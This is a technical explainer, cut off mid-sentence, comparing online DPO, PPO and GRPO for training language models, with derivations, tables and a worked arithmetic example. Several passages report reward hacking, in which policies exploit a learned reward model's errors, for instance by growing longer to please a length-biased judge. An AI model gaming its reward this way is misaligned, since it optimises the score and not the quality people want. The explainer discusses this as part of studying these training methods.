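# Online DPO, PPO and GRPO compared: reward signal, critics, credit assignment and engineering cost

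## The training loop that online DPO, PPO and GRPO share

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are algorithms for improving a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers use them to make the model follow instructions, give answers closer to what people prefer, and solve more mathematics and programming problems. DPO originally learned from a fixed set of existing responses, but its online form uses the same training loop as the other two. The model produces responses to a prompt, a judge outside the model evaluates them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make responses like the better ones more probable. The three methods differ in how they turn the judge's evaluations into weight adjustments.

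PPO was the first of the three to become standard for language models. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, training the model against a second network that predicted human preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) removed both the second network and the sampling of new responses. In February 2024, *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2024) restored the sampling by running DPO on fresh responses. The same month, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a variant of PPO that needs fewer computing resources. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then used GRPO at scale to train a reasoning model, and wide adoption followed. Lambert's *Lecture 3*, from a course on these methods, calls GRPO the go-to algorithm for reinforcement learning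 on language models. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training and reinforcement learning grow from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

### The loop and a running example

In reinforcement learning, the field PPO and GRPO come from, the model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt $x$. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. One iteration of the loop goes as follows.

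1. Draw a batch of prompts from a dataset.
2. Sample responses to each prompt from the policy.
3. Have the judge score or rank the responses.
4. Update the weights, and go back to step 1 with the changed policy.

PPO can learn from a single response per prompt. Online DPO needs two, one better and one worse, and GRPO needs a group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses to each question, and *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16. The three methods otherwise share the same loop. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one implementation for both DPO and GRPO, changing only how the software arranges the judged responses in a batch and which loss it minimizes.

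Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the policy, which gets this sort of question right about one time in four, produces four responses.

| Response | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 = 20 + 4 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 | 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 |
| B | 24 = 20 + 4 | 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58 | 340 + 58 = 398 | 0 |
| C | 24 = 20 + 4 | 17 × 20 = 320, 17 × 4 = 68 | 320 + 68 = 388 | 0 |
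| D | 24 = 20 + 4 | 17 × 20 = 340, and 4 left as it is | 340 + 4 = 344 | 0 |

Only A is right. Its second step is decisive because all four responses open in the same way and only an easy addition remains after the two products. The judge gives an outcome reward, a single number for the finished response, so the reward doesn't identify the decisive step.

### Checkers, reward models and the Bradley–Terry model

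For a multiplication problem, the judge can be a short program that extracts the final answer and compares it with 408. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) states the usual rule for GRPO, with reward 1 for an answer equivalent to the reference answer and 0 for any other. Equivalent answers can be written differently, such as 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2, so Lanchantin and colleagues used an open-source tool, Math-Verify, to recognize them. For programming problems, *DeepSeek-R1* describes running the code against a set of tests.

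Such a checker grades the final answer exactly but ignores the rest of the response, so a response that reached 408 through two errors that cancel would earn the same reward as A. Lanchantin and colleagues dropped multiple-choice questions from their training data because the policy can pick an option without any useful reasoning. They also dropped proofs, because a checker that matches answers cannot grade them.

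No one can write a comparable program for "summarize this article". The judge then has to be a person, a language model with instructions to compare responses, or a reward model, which is a network that predicts human judgement as a single number. People find it easier to rank responses than to put consistent numbers on them, so developers need some way of getting from rankings to numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

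$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Fitting a reward model means minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over many pairs in which people chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, which raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

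Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability the formula gives, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a shift for each prompt. Bradley–Terry also assumes a noisy judge, who is certain to prefer the higher-reward response only if the gap between the rewards is infinite. The checker puts A first every time, but with its rewards for A and B, the formula has A winning only 73% of the time.

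Human judgements are quite noisy. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, and found that the labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on the rankings predicted the preferences of the labelers who supplied them with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70%. A language model instructed to compare responses does about as well. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, Google's PaLM 2-L matched human preferences on about 70% of pairs when they averaged its judgements over both orders of presentation to cancel its position bias.

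Training against a learned reward model will exploit the model's errors, a failure known as reward hacking. Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses grow longer during online training because their reward model favoured length. The *DeepSeek-R1* team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason and because retraining them takes substantial compute. The team had to use them for general conversation, but limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning after finding that more steps made reward hacking more likely.

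### The common objective

If reward were all that counted, training would push the policy towards whatever text scores highest, however strange. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for holding it back: a reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was trained on, and a policy without restraint may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The standard objective therefore rewards the policy for good responses and charges it for moving away from its starting point:

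$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward when prompts $x$ come from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses $y$ come from the policy itself. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model normally taken at the start of this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over prompts and the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised.

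In the multiplication example, counting only whether a response is right, suppose training raises the chance of a right answer from 1/4 to 9/10. Expected reward rises by 0.65, and the divergence is about 0.95. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty exceeds the gain in reward. At 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty is about 0.04, and at the 0.001 of *DeepSeek-R1* it is negligible. *DeepSeekMath* scored responses with a learned reward model, while *DeepSeek-R1* used checkers for reasoning tasks, where a weak penalty is less of a risk. As Lambert notes in the lecture, an accurate reward leaves less to exploit, and some developers who use one drop the KL term entirely. The reference policy is not always fixed, either. *DeepSeek-R1* replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps.

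PPO and GRPO optimize this objective by estimating its gradient. DPO converts the same objective into a loss on pairs of responses.

### The policy gradient and the purpose of a baseline

The gradient of expected reward looks awkward at first, because changing the weights changes which responses turn up. For one prompt, and leaving the KL term aside,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

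The last step uses $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. Its effect is to put the policy's own probabilities back in front, so the sum is once more an average over responses from the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

Anyone who can sample responses can now estimate it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter on these algorithms, reads the product as two pieces of information: the gradient of the log-probability gives the direction in which the weights must move to make a response more likely, and the reward gives how far to move and whether to go forwards or back. The reward enters only as a multiplier. No one has to differentiate the judge, which is why a program returning 1 or 0 will do. (The KL penalty fits the same formula: subtract $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$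 from the reward.)

The raw estimate is noisy. Only A has a nonzero reward, so the other three responses, B, C and D, contribute nothing to the update. To reduce the noise, we multiply by the advantage $r - b$ instead of $r$, where the baseline $b$ is ideally the expected reward on this prompt. With a baseline of 1/4, A has an advantage of 3/4 and each wrong response has one of −1/4, so the update now also makes B, C and D less likely.

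Subtracting the baseline does not bias the estimate. As long as $b$ does not depend on which response came up, the part it contributes is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

since probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights. What changes is the spread. Shrink the policy to a single weight $\theta$ that sets the chance of a right answer, $p = \sigma(\theta)$, with $p = 1/4$. The gradient of the log-probability is then 3/4 for a right answer and −1/4 for a wrong one, and the gradient estimate from one sampled response behaves as follows.

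| Rewards (right, wrong) | Baseline | Mean of the estimate | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | none | 0.1875 | 0.105 |
| 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |
| 11, 10 | none | 0.1875 | 21.7 |
| 11, 10 | 10.25 | 0.1875 | 0.047 |

With rewards of 1 and 0 the baseline cuts the variance by rather more than half. The lower rows are the more telling ones. Rewards of 11 and 10 express the same preference as 1 and 0, and a reward model could as easily produce them, because Bradley–Terry leaves the constant open. Without a baseline the variance is then more than four hundred times as large, and the useful signal is buried. (The expected reward is not quite the best possible baseline. In this toy case 3/4 would remove the noise altogether, but finding that value requires the sizes of the gradients, and in practice people settle for the expected reward.)

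PPO and GRPO both have to estimate the expected reward, because it isn't known exactly. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to do this, while GRPO uses the average reward of the group.

### Offline, semi-online and online training

The derivation assumes that the responses come from the current policy. DPO's loss does not need that assumption, and DPO was originally an offline method. Rafailov and colleagues build a dataset of preference pairs before training begins, or reuse a public one, and the policy gets no feedback on its own responses during training. Guo and colleagues point out that such data can differ from what the policy would generate, for two reasons. A different model may have generated the responses, and even if the policy generated them itself, its outputs change as it trains. They checked the first mismatch with GPT-2 Large, which assigned clearly lower probabilities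 to responses from PaLM 2 than to its own.

Lanchantin and colleagues classify training by $s$, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the sampling model. Online training has $s = 1$, so every batch comes from the current policy. Offline training never refreshes that model, so $s = \infty$. Anything in between is semi-online, for which they tried $s = 5$, 10 and 100.

By this strict measure, much of what is called online training is slightly semi-online. Lambert's lecture gives two to four gradient steps per batch of responses as typical for PPO. *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the policy had been updated 15 times since sampling when it trained on the last batch. PPO and GRPO tolerate small delays like this by reweighting each token and clipping the weights. "Online" also describes only the responses and the judgments of them.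 The reward model may have been trained on older text, as it was for InstructGPT, where most of the comparisons were between responses from earlier, supervised models.

Comparisons of "DPO versus PPO" have often set offline DPO against online PPO, which changes both the loss and the freshness of the data. Guo and colleagues held the loss fixed. On a summarization task, human raters preferred online DPO to offline DPO in 64% of cases and offline DPO in 8%, with ties making up the rest. Two other losses for preference pairs showed the same pattern. Their comparison still changes the judge, since the offline runs learned from human labels and the online runs from PaLM 2-L's. Lanchantin and colleagues also kept the judge constant, using one answer checker for every run, and accuracy on the Math500 test rose from 53.7% with offline DPO to 58.7% with online DPO. Stale data may therefore explain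 much of DPO's reputed weakness against PPO. A fair comparison of the algorithms has to give all three fresh responses, and online DPO then differs from PPO and GRPO in how it uses the judge's verdict.

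## Online DPO and its implicit reward

Online DPO uses only the judge's choice of the better of two responses. It ignores how much better that response is, which discards information when the judge gives graded scores. Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from the closed-form solution to the KL-regularized objective, so training no longer has to estimate the gradient of expected reward by reinforcement learning.

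### From the objective to a loss on pairs

Take one prompt $x$ and suppose that we know the reward function $r$. Build a new policy by multiplying the reference policy's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaling:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

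$$r(x,y) = \beta \big( \log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \big).$$

Now put this expression in place of $r$ in the objective. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. In the multiplication example, where the reference policy is right a quarter of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ is right 48% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of every right answer is multiplied by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, before rescaling, and the optimal policy is right more than 99.9% of the time.

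This solution is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. DPO gets round the problem by comparing two responses to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it drops out of the difference:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

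The Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but this difference. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. The quantity that then takes the place of the reward is the implicit reward,

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

DPO fits it to the judge's choices just as one would fit a reward model, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) \big).$$

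The implicit reward is positive for responses that training has made more likely than under the reference policy and negative for those it has made less likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that DPO still has a reward model, which is the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, writing the reward in this form loses no generality. Bradley–Terry determines each prompt's rewards only up to an additive constant, and one choice of constant always makes $Z(x)$ equal to 1, so that the reward is exactly $\beta$ times a log-ratio.

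### The gradient, with numbers

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

A descent step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor in front scales the step according to the margin, $\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$, and is largest when the implicit reward ranks the two responses in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues left this factor out, the model's text degenerated.

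Let A be the chosen response and B the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$. Suppose the reference policy generates each with probability 10%.

| | Log-ratio of A | Log-ratio of B | Probability of A | Probability of B | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5β |
| After some training | +2 | −3 | 74% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378β |
| If training had gone wrong | −3 | +2 | 0.5% | 74% | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622β |

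In the middle row, the policy already strongly prefers A, but the weight has fallen by only a quarter because $\beta$ is small. For the margin to reach 1, where Bradley–Terry gives A a 73% chance of winning, the odds of A against B must grow by a factor of 22,000.

### The online algorithm and its judge

Guo and colleagues turned this loss into an online method with few changes. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the current policy, had the judge pick the better one, and took one gradient step on the DPO loss before sampling again. They used batches of 128 and kept the reference policy fixed at the supervised model from which training began. In this online setup, the policy's weights affect the loss by setting the probabilities in it and by determining which responses are sampled. Guo and colleagues differentiated only through the probabilities and treated the sampled responses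 and their labels as fixed data. Each update is therefore an ordinary DPO step, and online DPO needs no policy gradient or critic.

Online DPO does need an outside judge that can identify 408 as the correct answer, because the implicit reward is part of the loss and supplies no labels. At the start of training, the implicit reward is zero for all four responses in the example, so it can't be used to rank A against B. Later, it would only reproduce the order the policy already has. If B had moved ahead of A by chance early on, labels from the implicit reward would make B the chosen response and widen the error.

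The quality of the judge limits what online training can achieve. Guo and colleagues trained the smallest PaLM 2 model on summarization with judges of three sizes and used Gemini Pro to compare the results. With the largest judge, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of comparisons. It won 47% with the middle-sized judge and 36% with a judge the same size as the policy. Offline DPO had learned from human labels, and training on fresh responses did not make up for replacing those labels with a weak judge's.

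A judge that takes instructions is also easy to redirect. When Guo and colleagues told theirs to prefer responses that were "helpful and very short", the average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 40. Human ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, just above the 3.19 the model scored before training. People could in principle do the judging, but training took about 2,000 steps and 256,000 samples to visibly change the model's behaviour.

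*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) extends DPO's equivalence with reward modelling to the online case. Suppose that after every new comparison we minimized the DPO loss exactly over all comparisons so far. We would get the same sequence of policies as by refitting a reward model each time and solving the KL-regularized objective for it. Guo and colleagues' algorithm takes only one gradient step on each batch, so it only approximates the procedure in the theorem.

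### Which two responses to compare

Two samples often get the same score from the checker, so neither is preferred. On the multiplication prompt, a pair contains one right and one wrong answer only 37.5% of the time. Four samples include both kinds 68% of the time, and sixteen do so 99% of the time. Since a checker gives every right answer the same score, the simplest way to choose a pair is to draw one right and one wrong response at random. In the example, A has to be the chosen response, and B, C and D are equally likely to be the rejected one.

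A reward model seldom gives two responses the same score, so pairs can be chosen more selectively. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual recipe, which is to sample $K$ responses, score them all, and pair the highest with the lowest. This maximizes the score gap, but it also selects for the judge's mistakes, because a response can rank first by being overrated. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) paired the best and worst of 16 responses under a judge that favored longer ones, and the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

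*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested whether online DPO can save on expensive labels by sending the judge only the most informative pairs. With a fixed budget for labels and training, it found that choosing pairs at random was hard to beat.

A rule for choosing pairs can only use responses that the policy writes. A policy that always gave the same answer would learn nothing from further rounds, as Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*. They add a bonus to the DPO objective proportional to $1/\sqrt{N + \lambda}$, where $N$ estimates how often a similar prompt and response have already appeared in the data and $\lambda$ is a constant. Unfamiliar responses get a larger bonus, so the policy keeps trying them. Zephyr and Llama 3 models trained with the bonus followed instructions better than those trained with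 several other online methods.

### IPO and SLiC

The same loop works with other losses on pairs. Write $h$ for the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so that DPO's margin is $\beta h$. Guo and colleagues also tried Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}} = \max(0,\, 1 - \beta h).$$

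At $\beta = 0.1$ they behave as follows.

| $h$ | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 25 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 225 | 0 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, while SLiC's stops falling at a gap of 10. IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 5, which A and B have reached in the worked example, and if the gap grows past that, training narrows it again. The three losses use $\beta$ differently, so its values are not comparable across them. Guo and colleagues set it to 0.1 for DPO, 1.0 for IPO and 0.002 for SLiC.

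IPO's target has its own justification. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that IPO keeps the KL penalty but replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability that a response beats one from the reference policy. That probability can't exceed 1, so the reward is limited even for a response that always wins. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models Through Online Preference Optimisation* shows that IPO is equivalent to Nash Mirror Descent, which looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time.

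The choice of loss mattered less than using fresh data. Human raters on the summarization task gave the online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC average scores of 3.95, 3.84 and 3.85 out of 5. The offline versions scored 3.46, 2.93 and 3.23.

### Methods that label pairs with the implicit reward

A few methods do use the policy's own implicit reward to rank its responses. They start from a model already trained with DPO on labels from an outside judge, so its log-ratios reflect some of the preferences in those labels. In Chen and colleagues' method, DICE, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the implicit reward picks the best and worst. The model then goes through another round of DPO on these pairs, with the latest policy as the reference. A length penalty brought the average length difference between chosen and rejected responses down from 1,031 characters to −21. The training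 data also included some of the pairs from the original round of DPO.

The main test of DICE was AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's, here with a correction for length. Two rounds of DICE raised a Llama 3 8B model's score from 18.2% to 27.6% with no new outside labels. The gains did not continue beyond three rounds. *SAIL* likewise uses the equivalence between rewards and policies to improve a model on its own samples.

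The reliability of such labels depends on how well the implicit reward generalizes. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data. The two were about equally accurate on new examples from the same source. On data from other sources, the explicit model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit model's accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at worst. Two further rounds of DPO with an explicit reward model as judge raised a Gemma 2B model's AlpacaEval score from 10.1% to 13.9%, compared with 11.1% when the implicit reward was used.

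Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The implicit reward instead adds up the log-probabilities of the response's particular tokens. Making one wording more likely can therefore lower the reward of another wording with the same meaning, by taking probability away from it.

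In the cleanest experiment by Razin and colleagues, explicit and implicit reward models both learned to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, and ranked the original responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' fell to about 2%. With ordinary chat data the gap was smaller. On new examples from the same dataset, the explicit models scored 75% and the implicit models 65%. The implicit models did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, scoring 72% to the explicit models' 62%.

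In the same work, Razin and colleagues tested a rival explanation, that implicit reward models perform poorly because they must be able to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit models were 99% accurate, although they could not produce a single valid route.

Chen and colleagues' results conflict with those of Lin and colleagues. On 500 pairs of responses from Chen and colleagues' own policy, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same preference data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 comparisons. Each figure has a sampling error of about two points, so the evidence for the lead over the first model is stronger than for the lead over the second. The choice of prompts may explain much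 of the conflict, because Chen and colleagues took theirs from the dataset used to train the implicit reward, while Lin and colleagues used a different set. An implicit reward therefore seems usable for a round or two on prompts similar to its training data, but a separate judge is safer otherwise.

### Where a lower loss stops meaning a better policy

The derivation assumed labels that follow Bradley–Terry, in which the worse response sometimes wins. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge prefers A to B, and $m$ the margin. The expected loss is

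$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-m),$$

and it is smallest when $\sigma(m) = p$, that is, at $m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A judge who chooses A 73% of the time leads to a margin of 1, which matches the reward gap between A and B. The policy ends up at the optimum of the KL-regularized objective.

If an answer checker always chooses A, then $p = 1$ and there is no finite optimum, because increasing the margin always lowers the loss. The same happens with a reward model if the response with the higher score always wins. The gradient with respect to each response's log-probability shrinks in size from $0.5\beta$ at the start to $0.007\beta$ at a margin of 5, but it never reaches zero. How far the policy moves then depends on the learning rate and the length of training, and $\beta$ no longer sets a fixed limit.

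Online DPO samples new answers throughout training, so it stops training on the pair A and B once the policy no longer generates B. When every sampled answer to a prompt is correct, the checker has no pairs left to label. With a fixed dataset, A and B would keep appearing until training ended.

More surprisingly, the chosen response can become less likely while the loss improves. The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes, it does not require the chosen response to gain probability relative to the reference. Suppose the log-ratios were −1 for A and −6 for B. The margin is again 0.5 and the loss 0.474, as in the successful case, but A has dropped from 10% to 3.7% and B is close to zero. If the lost probability goes to other wrong answers, the policy's chance of being right falls from 25% to about 19%,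 so the expected reward falls even though the loss has improved.

A could not become less likely in a single small step if each response had its own adjustable score, because raising A's score and lowering B's would always make A more likely. But a language model uses the same weights to produce both, and A and B are nearly identical texts, so making B less likely can also make A less likely. This drop is sometimes correct. When the judge compares C with D, which are both wrong, the best policy makes both less likely, including the winner.

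Hu and colleagues raise a broader objection. The DPO and IPO losses depend on the policy only through $h$, which is zero when the policy equals the reference, and for almost any set of preferences some move away from zero lowers the loss. Training therefore pushes the policy off the reference even on prompts where the reference was already ideal, by which they mean that it reproduced the spread of human preferences. They prove that under fairly mild assumptions, a policy that minimizes such a loss cannot improve on prompts where the reference was weak without getting worse on prompts where it was ideal. This is a weak argument for PPO or GRPO, because the optimum of the KL-regularized objective also departs from the reference wherever rewards differ.

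Fresh samples are the main remedy for lost probability. If that probability moves to another wrong answer, the policy will soon generate that answer and the judge can reject it. Offline DPO has no such check, which fits Guo and colleagues' summarization results. Offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply at around 3,500 steps, while online DPO's kept rising. Developers who can't generate fresh samples can use Weighted Preference Optimization, which *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* describes as giving more weight to stored pairs that the current policy could plausibly have generated. This method keeps DPO's relative margin, so the chosen response can still lose probability.

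### Moving the reference policy

The reference policy can also change during training. Each time the current policy replaces it, every implicit reward goes back to zero and the next margins count only what has happened since. The penalty then limits the distance travelled between refreshes, and the total distance has no fixed limit. If each of $T$ rounds reached its optimum under the same rewards, the result would be

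$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for a single round with $\beta$ divided by $T$. At $\beta = 1$, the chance of a right answer to the multiplication problem would rise from 25% to 48%, then 71%, then 87%.

*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that the reference should always be the policy that generated the responses. Earlier online methods sampled from a changing policy but measured its drift from the original model. Xu and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with each method on the same amount of preference data and counted how often its responses beat human-written reference texts. Averaged over summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, the win rate was 77.2% for offline DPO, 88.3% for online DPO with a fixed reference, and 93.6% for BPO. On summarization alone, BPO with one extra round of sampling and labelling had a win rate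 of 80.2%, compared with 72.0% for offline DPO.

BPO's most frequent setting refreshes the reference before every step. The gap $h$ is then always zero when the gradient is computed, so DPO, IPO and SLiC all push in the same direction and differ only in the size of the step. Consistent with this, the three versions of BPO finished within a point of one another, at 93.6%, 93.7% and 92.8%. Because the gap never grows, the weight on the gradient never shrinks, and the loss no longer limits its own updates. This may be why Xu and colleagues found frequent refreshes unstable. They steadied training by optimizing five LoRA adapters (small sets of additional weights) and merging them afterwards.

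Xu and colleagues' results probably make BPO look somewhat better than it is, because the same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the finished policies. A policy that had learned to exploit that model's errors would also have scored well. All the runs used $\beta = 0.1$, but BPO's reference was refreshed during training, so BPO was freer than the other methods to move away from its starting point, and this may explain some of its lead. Xu and colleagues did rule out the possibility that a refreshed reference helps only because it is a better model. They gave the other online methods a high-quality fixed reference, and BPO still performed better.

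## The explicit reward in PPO and GRPO

In PPO and GRPO, the judge's numerical score scales the update, while Online DPO uses only which of two responses scored higher. The methods therefore respond differently to the scale of the scores, small differences in quality, and errors by the judge.

### One score through PPO

Take response A from the multiplication example and treat each of its three steps as a single token. The checker gives the finished response a reward of 1. PPO places that reward on the last token and subtracts a KL penalty at every token, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as the usual arrangement. If $T$ is the last token, the reward at token $t$ is

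$$r_t = r(x,y)\,\mathbb{1}[t = T] \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has already made the second step more likely than under the reference policy. PPO computes each token's advantage by adding up the rewards from that token to the end and subtracting a baseline. A critic normally estimates a separate baseline for each token, but this example uses 0.25 for every token.

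| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to the reference | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| KL penalty | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Judge's score | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | 0 | −0.10 | 0.98 |
| Sum of rewards from here on | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Advantage | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The decisive second step ends up with a smaller advantage than the easy addition after it, because the policy has moved furthest from the reference on that step. The penalty on a single token can also add to the reward, because the log-ratio is negative when training has made the token less likely than it was under the reference. The penalty is guaranteed to be zero or more only when averaged over the policy's own responses.

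### The clipped objective

Sampling is slow, so PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, the policy no longer matches $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy that wrote them. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which starts at 1, and maximizes

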